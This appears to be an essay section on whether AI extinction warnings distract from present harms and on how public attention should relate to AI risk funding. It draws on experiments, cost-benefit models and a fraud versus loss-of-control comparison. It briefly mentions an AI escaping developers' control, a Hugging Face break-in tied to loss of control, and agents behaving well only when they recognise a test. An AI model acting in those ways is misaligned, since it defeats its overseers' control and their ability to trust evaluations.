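Critics argue that warnings of extinction from AI draw attention away from the harms it already causes. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (April 2025). They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third.

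Each participant saw five headlines with short introductions, all about either AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, except for a control group that saw none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in content but not tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how big their impact would be.

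The table shows how the extinction headlines changed the ratings compared with the control group. "Clear" means the result remained statistically significant after correcting for the large number of tests.

| Rating | Study | Scale | Change | Clear? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | Yes |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | Yes |
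| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | Yes |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | No |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | No |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | No |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | Narrowly missed |
| Impact of immediate harm | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | No |

Warnings of extinction therefore made extinction seem more plausible without making present harms seem less plausible. Participants still rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones. Only the fall of 0.42 in the second study suggests distraction, and the larger third study didn't reproduce it. Judging by the reported significance level, the third study is compatible with a fall of at most about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale.

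These are the effects of reading five headlines once, and years of coverage might have larger effects. Ratings also can't show which risk people would rank first. Hoes and Gilardi asked for rankings in the first two studies but based their test of distraction on the ratings.

A bigger limitation for this comparison is that the experiments tested individuals' views, while critics often worry about institutions. A reader can worry about both extinction and biased hiring software, but an editor with one space on the front page and a foundation with a fixed budget have to choose. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly accepts the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals but considers the effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention unresolved.

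Crowding out isn't inevitable in institutions either. The Olympics displaced disasters from half-hour broadcasts, but a website has no fixed length. Eisensee and Strömberg found that networks were about 7 percentage points more likely to cover a disaster if they had just covered one of the same type on another continent. A story about an AI system that escapes its developers' control might similarly make editors more interested in other AI failures. A donor who gives to AI safety because they fear extinction might otherwise have given to malaria prevention, in which case the donation would take no money from work on other AI risks.

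*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions another version of the argument, that talk of extinction creates hype, which attracts investment to AI and diverts effort from addressing present harms. It suggests a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT attracted the investment and the faster development that followed made more people worry about extinction. Even if the talk attracted investment, that wouldn't necessarily reduce the effort to address present harms.

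### Concrete harms as a route to action on catastrophe

Some campaigners want to use attention to one risk to reduce another. *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, published in November 2025 by people at two policy organisations and a campaign agency, argues that talk of extinction doesn't move the public to act. It gives three psychological reasons: people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and struggle to engage with dangers unlike anything in their own lives.

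The paper's message test was better designed for this purpose than most polls because it made people choose. Respondents saw four of 18 messages at a time and picked the most and least compelling. Jobs and children ranked first and extinction last. But respondents only said which messages would make them more likely to sign a petition or contact a representative, and nobody checked whether they did. In focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected their own employment to political action.

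This doesn't contradict Hoes and Gilardi, because a headline can make extinction seem more plausible without making anyone write to a politician.

The paper also argues that laws passed because of concrete harms could reduce catastrophic risks. For example, public anger over suicides linked to chatbots might lead to compulsory safety tests before release, independent audits and protection for whistleblowers. A regulator could later use the same tests and audits to look for dangerous capabilities. The paper compares this with how separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy merged into environmental policy.

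This route is plausible but untested, and the paper describes how it could fail. Legislators might stop at age limits for chatbots, which would do nothing about bioweapons, or the industry might successfully portray the campaign as a moral panic. The psychological explanations also come from work on other subjects and haven't been tested on messages about AI.

If the strategy worked, news coverage of children's safety would rise, and some of the resulting effort would reduce the risk of catastrophe. Researchers who looked only for a link between coverage of a risk and later spending on the same risk would miss this effect.

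### Telling a delay from a lasting mismatch

Yearly figures for each risk would show whether a gap closes. Suppose a risk's share of coverage jumps from 10% to 20% and stays there, while its share of money starts at 10%. A simple model of what happens next is:

yearly change in *r* = *k* × (*s* − *r* − *m*)

As before, *s* is the share of coverage and *r* is the share of money. The speed of the response is *k*, and *m* is the gap that funders will tolerate indefinitely. The table shows the gap in percentage points over three years.

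| Scenario | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay only (*k* = 0.5, *m* = 0) | +10 | +5 | +2.5 | +1.3 |
| Delay and a lasting mismatch (*k* = 0.5, *m* = 6) | +10 | +8 | +7 | +6.5 |
| No response (*k* = 0) | +10 | +10 | +10 | +10 |

All three look the same at first, so analysts can't tell them apart with one year of data. A gap can also close without any action by funders if coverage falls back to 10%, as Downs would predict. Analysts should therefore check whether coverage or funding changed.

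Researchers could study the direction of influence with lagged comparisons, which relate one year's figures to the next year's. One comparison would test whether last year's coverage helps predict this year's money after accounting for last year's money. Another would test whether money helps predict later coverage in the same way. Adding coverage of *other* risks would help detect the kind of spillover that campaigners hope for.

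Hardly any data exist yet to test whether attention and money influence each other. The best count of coverage by risk ends in October 2024, and most AI safety funding isn't clearly divided by risk. An annual series that began in 2026 would have only 28 year-to-year changes by 2030, four for each of the seven MIT domains, and they wouldn't be independent, because a rise in one domain's share means a fall in another's. Researchers should date money by when a funder approved it, since later spending from a three-year grant would otherwise look like a response to news that came out after the grant was approved.

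Even a clear lag between attention and funding wouldn't prove that one influenced the other, because the same event could cause both. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 probably produced headlines within days, and it could lead to grants in 2027 because funders studied the incident itself rather than read about it in the press. Natural experiments like the Olympics are better at ruling out a common cause.

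Forecasts would add a test that is harder to adjust after the results are known. One group of forecasters could predict next year's budgets using only past budgets and published plans, while another also used data on news coverage and public concern. If the second group's errors were consistently smaller across several dozen budgets, that would show that data on attention helps predict spending. Britain's AI Security Institute would be a good case because its planned £60 million a year gives a clear baseline for measuring any increase.

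The same method works in reverse, by forecasting poll results with and without data on publicity spending. A suitable question would be whether the share of Americans who see a high risk of extinction from AI will rise from 33% in October 2026 to more than 40% in October 2027. The pollster would have to use the same wording and polling method both times.

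## What a gap does and does not say about priorities

A lasting gap between attention and spending is a mistake only if money should follow attention, and many people think it should follow something else. Most arguments about AI spending rest on one of three standards: money should go to the risks that worry the public, to the risks that do the most harm, or to the work where the next dollar would prevent the most harm. People who apply different standards to the same data can justify very different budgets.

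### Following public concern

Part of the case for following public concern is democratic, because the public funds government spending and would suffer much of the harm. The experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* judged AI users and the general public to be the most vulnerable to AI risks, but gave developers, governments and regulators the most responsibility for reducing them. If the people who set the budgets have less to lose than everyone else, public pressure may be one of the few things that make them act.

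People may also know or care about things that experts leave out. The psychologist Paul Slovic, who worked on a 1979 comparison of newspaper coverage with causes of death, argues that experts tend to judge a risk by the number of deaths, while other people also consider whether anyone chose the risk, who bears it and whether they trust the authorities in charge. Someone who fears facial recognition more than car crashes may know that car crashes kill more people. Margolis, in *A New Account of Expert/Lay Conflicts of Risk Intuition*, calls Slovic's explanation the prevailing view of why experts and the public disagree, but disputes it.

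Ignorance alone is unlikely to explain the public's worries about AI. O'Donovan and colleagues found that when AI researchers chose from a list of harms, their top three were the same as the British public's in a 2023 survey. The two groups differed more on the overall balance, with 28% of the public and 9% of the researchers saying that AI's risks outweigh its benefits. The comparison is rough because the researchers came from 92 countries. Both groups could also be wrong about how much harm each risk does.

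The main objection is that public concern can grow without new evidence. *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) starts from the "availability heuristic", people's habit of judging how likely something is by how easily they can think of an example. After a frightening story, people who know little about the danger take other people's alarm as evidence, and some who have doubts keep quiet to avoid disapproval. With fewer people openly disagreeing, the alarm seems more credible and more people join in. Kuran and Sunstein call this an availability cascade and say campaigners, companies and officials sometimes try to start one.

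One of Kuran and Sunstein's examples is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State with buried chemical waste, which became a national story in 1978. They imagine a resident who at first thinks her neighbours are overreacting, but who meets fewer and fewer people who agree with her and begins to wonder whether she has missed something obvious. They say that scientists later found the alleged health hazards essentially unfounded, yet the fear of abandoned waste sites persisted.

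But cascades can also hide real dangers. If people treat anyone who warns about a risk as a fanatic, others who share the worry will say nothing, and Kuran and Sunstein accept that such silence can lead to many deaths. They also think campaigns often do good by overcoming public apathy. Low concern is therefore no more reliable than high concern. Before the break-in at Hugging Face, for example, some people may have kept quiet about losing control of AI because they thought the danger was small, and others because they didn't want to look foolish.

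Kuran and Sunstein accept that governments can take public opinion into account when setting priorities. For example, regulating bicycles might save more lives than regulating coal-fired power plants. A government could still reasonably put the power plants first if people still think some kinds of risk are worse than others once they know the facts. A pollster could apply this test to AI by asking people about a risk before and after they read an accurate summary of the evidence. If their concern disappeared after they read the summary, it would be a poor basis for a budget.

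### Following severity

Setting priorities by severity is appealing because it treats equal harms equally. A death from a cause that gets little attention matters as much as one that makes the front page, and people who attract no sympathy or publicity still count.

ISO 31000, an international standard for risk management, tells organisations to balance the benefits of each option for treating a risk against its costs, effort and disadvantages, and to consider the views of the people affected (ISO, 2018). After evaluating a risk, an organisation may decide to "do nothing further". This approach is closer to weighing marginal benefit and public concern than to giving the most money to the worst risk. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* cites the standard as advising organisations to spend effort in proportion to expected harm, but the standard's guidance on choosing how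 to treat risks contains no such rule.

Spending in proportion to severity could waste a lot of money on risks that are very hard to reduce. For example, a huge volcanic eruption could kill millions of people, but nobody knows how to stop one.

A defender of the severity standard could reply that risks usually differ more in severity than in how hard they are to reduce. Suppose doubling the money spent on a typical problem solves 10% of it, and each further doubling solves about another 10%. One doubling would solve a problem ten times as easy, but few problems are that easy. A problem ten times as hard would need ten doublings, or about a thousand times the money, to solve 10%. If most problems worth considering lie between these extremes, their difficulty differs by a factor of at most about 100. The severity of harms can differ by much more, as between a $2,000 scam and a pandemic.

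The reply is reasonable for choosing which risks to examine first. It fails for problems that nobody has any idea how to approach. It also depends on estimates of severity, which differ enormously for AI catastrophes.

### Following marginal benefit

The standard of marginal benefit deals with intractable problems directly, because money that would achieve nothing has no benefit. Many philanthropists estimate it with the importance, tractability and neglectedness framework, which multiplies three quantities:

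- **Importance:** good done ÷ percentage of the problem solved
- **Tractability:** percentage of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources
- **Neglectedness:** percentage increase in resources ÷ extra dollars

The percentages cancel, leaving the good done per extra dollar. Suppose that solving a problem completely would prevent $10 billion of harm, and that 10% more resources would solve 1% of the problem, preventing $100 million of harm. If the field has $20 million, another $1 million is a 5% increase, which solves 0.5% of the problem and prevents $50 million of harm. If the field has $200 million, the same $1 million prevents only $5 million of harm.

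The framework suits problems where each extra dollar does less than the one before, according to the EA Forum's *ITN framework*. It can mislead when a project needs a minimum amount of money to work. A vaccine programme with $1 million is extremely neglected, but a second million might achieve nothing if the trials cost $500 million. The philosophers Will MacAskill, Teruji Thomas and Aron Vallinder therefore replace neglectedness with "leverage", which describes how existing work affects the value of doing more.

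How neglected a problem looks also depends on how broadly people define it. Probably nobody funds work specifically on voice-cloning scams against retired teachers in Ohio, so that problem looks neglected even if banks spend heavily on protecting everyone's accounts.

The main objection, though, is that nobody can measure marginal benefit well. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, tries to do so for extinction, whether someone causes it with AI or an AI system causes it by itself. In his model, people choose between consuming their income and spending it to reduce a single future risk of extinction. The best choice satisfies:

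spending ÷ consumption = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The value of life is $10 million, a figure that US agencies commonly use, divided by average yearly consumption of $56,000, or about 180. With an effectiveness of 0.01 and a risk of 1%, the answer is:

0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%

Jones regards these as cautious values. In his fuller model, with a 1% risk and middling assumptions about effectiveness, the recommended spending is 15.8% of gross domestic product (GDP) a year. Halving the risk lowers this to 8.3%. He gives no weight to future generations in either case.

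The results vary widely with the assumptions. Gilson (2026) reports that the best level of spending averaged slightly over 8% of GDP across 10 million simulations, but was zero in about a third of them because the risk was negligible or spending did little to reduce it.

Supporters of the marginal benefit standard can reply that even a wide range is useful. Most of Jones's scenarios justify spending at least 1% of GDP, which for the United States is over $310 billion a year. That is about 170 times what the AI safety funders in Manifund's bulletin expect to give in 2026. Companies and governments also spend money on AI safety, but probably nowhere near enough to close the difference. Jones's model still can't show how to divide a budget between preventing extinction and preventing fraud, because it covers only extinction.

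### A large gap with ideal spending

A simple example shows why even a very large gap can be harmless. Suppose a funder has a budget of 100 for two risks, A and B, and that spending *x* on a risk produces this benefit:

benefit = *k* × ln(*x*)

Here *k* is 3 for risk A and 1 for risk B. The logarithm reflects that people do the easiest work first, so each extra dollar achieves less than the last. Owen Cotton-Barratt argues that many fields follow roughly this pattern. For example, the number of newly approved drugs in the United States grew steadily while research spending grew exponentially.

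The next dollar spent on a risk produces a benefit of about *k* ÷ *x*. If it would do more good for A than for B, the funder should move money to A, and the reverse. The best split is therefore the one where the two are equal:

3 ÷ A's budget = 1 ÷ B's budget

A should get three times as much as B, so the best split is 75 for A and 25 for B. Suppose A gets 25% of public attention and B gets 75%. The table shows what happens if the funder moves money towards the risk that gets more attention. The last column shows the total budget each split would need to do as much good as the best one.

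| Spending on A and B | Gap for A (percentage points) | Total benefit | Budget needed to match the best split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 and 25 | −50 | 16.17 | 100 |
| 50 and 50 | −25 | 15.65 | 114 |
| 25 and 75 | 0 | 13.97 | 173 |

The spending plan with the greatest benefit also has the largest gap between public attention and spending. Closing that gap completely lowers the benefit from 16.17 to 13.97, and the funder would need 73% more money to make up the loss.

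An analyst might also make the reverse mistake and take a gap of zero as a reason to change nothing. If the funder had started with 25 for A and 75 for B, the gap would be zero, but the next dollar would do nine times as much good for A as for B. If attention had been 75% for A and 25% for B, the best split would have had no gap. Changing the attention figures changes the gap without affecting the benefit of any spending.

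In this example, *k* combines how severe a risk is with how tractable it is. If A and B are equally tractable, A must be three times as severe, and it is best to spend in proportion to severity. This result assumes that benefits grow with the logarithm of spending. If they grew with the square root of spending, the best split would be 90 and 10, and if every dollar did as much good as the last, all the money should go to A. Cotton-Barratt cites a study of scientific fields that found a logarithmic pattern in mature fields and a square-root pattern in new ones. Research on AI risks is fairly new, so the best budget may be more concentrated than the severity estimates alone suggest.

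### Other explanations of a gap

A gap may also come from how people reduce a risk, or from spending missing from the data. The table lists five possible reasons other than a delay between attention and funding, with the evidence that would help to test each one.

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Work on one risk costs more | Shares of staff time match attention much better than shares of money do | Staff time and money show the same gap |
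| Private firms already pay | Companies' accounts, or their suppliers' sales, show large spending on the risk | Customers bear the losses and companies do little to prevent them |
| A law does the work of a budget | Harm falls after the law takes effect, but not in similar places without it | Nobody enforces the law, and companies carry on as before |
| A risk is quiet because prevention works | Records show many blocked attempts, and harm rises where someone removes the protection | Harm is just as rare where nobody takes precautions |
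| Sensitive work is secret | Auditors or legislators with access to the budget confirm that the work exists | People with access find little or no such work |

A gap may exist because one kind of work costs more, but that does not necessarily justify the gap. If work on B in the example becomes twice as expensive, the benefit of spending *x* on it becomes ln(*x* ÷ 2), which is ln(*x*) minus a constant, so the best split is still 75 and 25. Costs matter more when the amount of work is fixed. If a regulator must test every new model for both bias and knowledge of biological weapons, and the biological tests cost ten times as much, it should budget ten times as much for them.

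Private spending affects what other funders should do. Suppose banks already spend 40 on B and a philanthropist has the remaining 60. The philanthropist should give all of it to A, because the next dollar would still do twice as much good there. B's gap would then be 75 percentage points if an analyst counted only the philanthropist's grants, and 35 if the analyst also counted the banks' spending. Neither gap would be a reason for the philanthropist to fund B.

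A law can also make companies pay for prevention while adding very little to a government's budget. A rule that banks must refund victims of cloned-voice scams, for example, would give banks a strong reason to buy better detection software. Researchers couldn't tell whether this happened by counting laws. They would need to compare losses before and after the rule, preferably also with losses in a country without one.

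When a risk gets more money than attention, the public may be quiet because prevention has worked, because the risk was small from the start, or because people are ignoring a serious danger, as Kuran and Sunstein warn. Records of near misses would help to tell these explanations apart. A company that blocks a thousand serious attacks a month has better evidence that its defences work than one that has never seen an attack.

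Secrecy is the explanation most open to abuse because it is the hardest to test. An agency could answer any complaint about underfunding by hinting at classified work. Publishing total spending on each risk, without project details, would usually be enough to check the claim. Until someone with access has confirmed a figure, secret spending should count as unknown, not as evidence that funding is adequate.

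### Fraud

AI-enabled fraud is a common public concern, but hardly any of the money in Manifund's bulletin clearly goes towards preventing it. Comparing public concern with AI safety grants therefore produces a large positive gap.

A gap between public attention to AI-enabled fraud and known spending on it is weak evidence that the world spends too little, because banks have an obvious reason to prevent losses they would have to cover. Researchers could test whether private spending explains the gap by asking banks how much they spend on detecting cloned voices and fake documents, and who bears the losses. If banks cover most of the losses, their spending probably explains much of the gap, but if customers do, banks may spend much less than the harm would justify.

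The best remedy also depends on who bears the losses. If victims do, a law that shifts the losses to banks could lead banks to spend far more on prevention than a charity could afford. Where banks already pay, a grant for better detection software might only replace money they would have spent anyway. A philanthropist might do more good by helping people whom banks can't easily protect, such as those who send money through gift cards or cryptocurrency.

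Successful prevention doesn't explain the gap in this case, since fraud is common and visible. Secrecy may explain part of it, because banks don't want criminals to know how they detect scams. But banks could publish what they spend without revealing their methods.

### Loss of control

Loss of control probably receives a larger share of spending than of public attention. Few news stories about AI's harms mention it, but many AI safety funders regard it as one of the main reasons to give.

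Unpublished work can't explain this gap, because including AI companies' own safety research would make it larger. Costs could explain some of it, since safety researchers may need expensive computing power. Successful prevention is a less convincing explanation after the break-in at Hugging Face. Existing controls may have stopped worse incidents, but they didn't stop that one. Companies' records of blocked attempts would show how often the controls work.

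None of this shows whether loss of control gets too much money. That depends mostly on its probability and on how much the research helps. Suppose AI-enabled fraud costs $100 billion over five years, and losing control of an AI system could kill a million people in the same period. At Jones's $10 million per life, those deaths would be valued at $10 trillion, or 100 times the cost of the fraud.

The table shows the share of a joint budget that should go to loss of control if benefits are logarithmic, as in the earlier example.

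| Difficulty of reducing loss of control, compared with fraud | 0.1% probability | 1% probability | 10% probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten times as hard | 1% | 9% | 50% |
| Equally hard | 9% | 50% | 91% |
| Ten times as easy | 50% | 91% | 99% |

Expert panels and forecasting tournaments have produced estimates of catastrophic risk that range even more widely than the columns, although they don't all use the same definition. The best share for loss of control could therefore be almost anything. If the catastrophe killed everyone instead of a million people, the share would exceed 85% even in the top left cell.

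Better evidence on difficulty might help people choose between the cells, but more data on news coverage wouldn't. Researchers can collect some of that evidence now. If a method for controlling AI agents greatly reduces dangerous behaviour in tests and still works when companies use the agents, the problem is probably more tractable than sceptics think. If agents learn to behave well only when they recognise a test, it may be less tractable. The probability is harder to estimate, and funders may have to choose a budget that would be tolerable across several estimates.

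The joint budget in the table includes money from all sources, including banks. A philanthropist who put the chance of catastrophe at 1% and thought AI-enabled fraud and loss of control were equally hard problems should aim for equal total spending on each. If banks already spent more on fraud than everyone together spent on loss of control, the philanthropist should give nothing to fraud until the totals were equal.

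### What a philanthropist, a government and a newspaper should conclude

For a philanthropist who gives where extra money would do the most good, a gap is only a reason to re-examine their grants. If the public worries about a risk and nobody funds work on it, they should first check whether companies or laws already deal with it, and then ask what a new grant would achieve. Public attention can make a grant more useful. For example, a small grant to help draft a law on voice cloning might achieve much more while legislators are hearing complaints from victims.

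When a risk gets more money than attention, that alone is no reason for a philanthropist to cut its funding. But donors as large as Coefficient Giving can influence which research gets done, and the people affected can't vote them out. These donors therefore have good reason to publish their estimates of how severe and tractable each risk is, so that others can challenge them.

A government has less freedom than a philanthropist because it spends other people's money. The longtermist argument for preventing catastrophes appeals to the vast number of people who might live in the future. Shulman and Thornley argue that democratic governments can't base policy on it because it would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today. They believe that standard cost-benefit analysis, which compares what a policy costs with what it is worth to people now, is enough to justify much more spending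 on catastrophic risks. A philanthropist who cares mainly about future generations could reasonably go further than a government should.

A gap between public concern and spending gives a government at least a reason to explain itself. If the concern rests on a mistake, officials should correct it instead of paying for unnecessary protection. Kuran and Sunstein propose a public website with reliable information about risks, and more independence for civil servants when the public demands sudden changes. They also want officials to act on serious problems that the public overlooks. If the concern survives accurate information, perhaps because people object to software making decisions about them without their consent, the government should give it weight even when few deaths are expected.

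A newspaper has no reason to make its coverage match anyone's budget. Readers need to know about a new scam whether or not a foundation funds research on it. But when a risk gets a lot of money and little coverage, a reporter could ask what the money has achieved and who decided to spend it. When a risk gets a lot of coverage and little money, a reporter could find out who is responsible for preventing the harm and whether they are doing it.

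Editors should also check their sources, since careless reporting can help start a cascade. Kuran and Sunstein describe how journalism students in Tennessee mailed many newspapers a fake press release from a fictitious campaign group. Most ignored it, but many printed the story without checking it, and one added made-up details.
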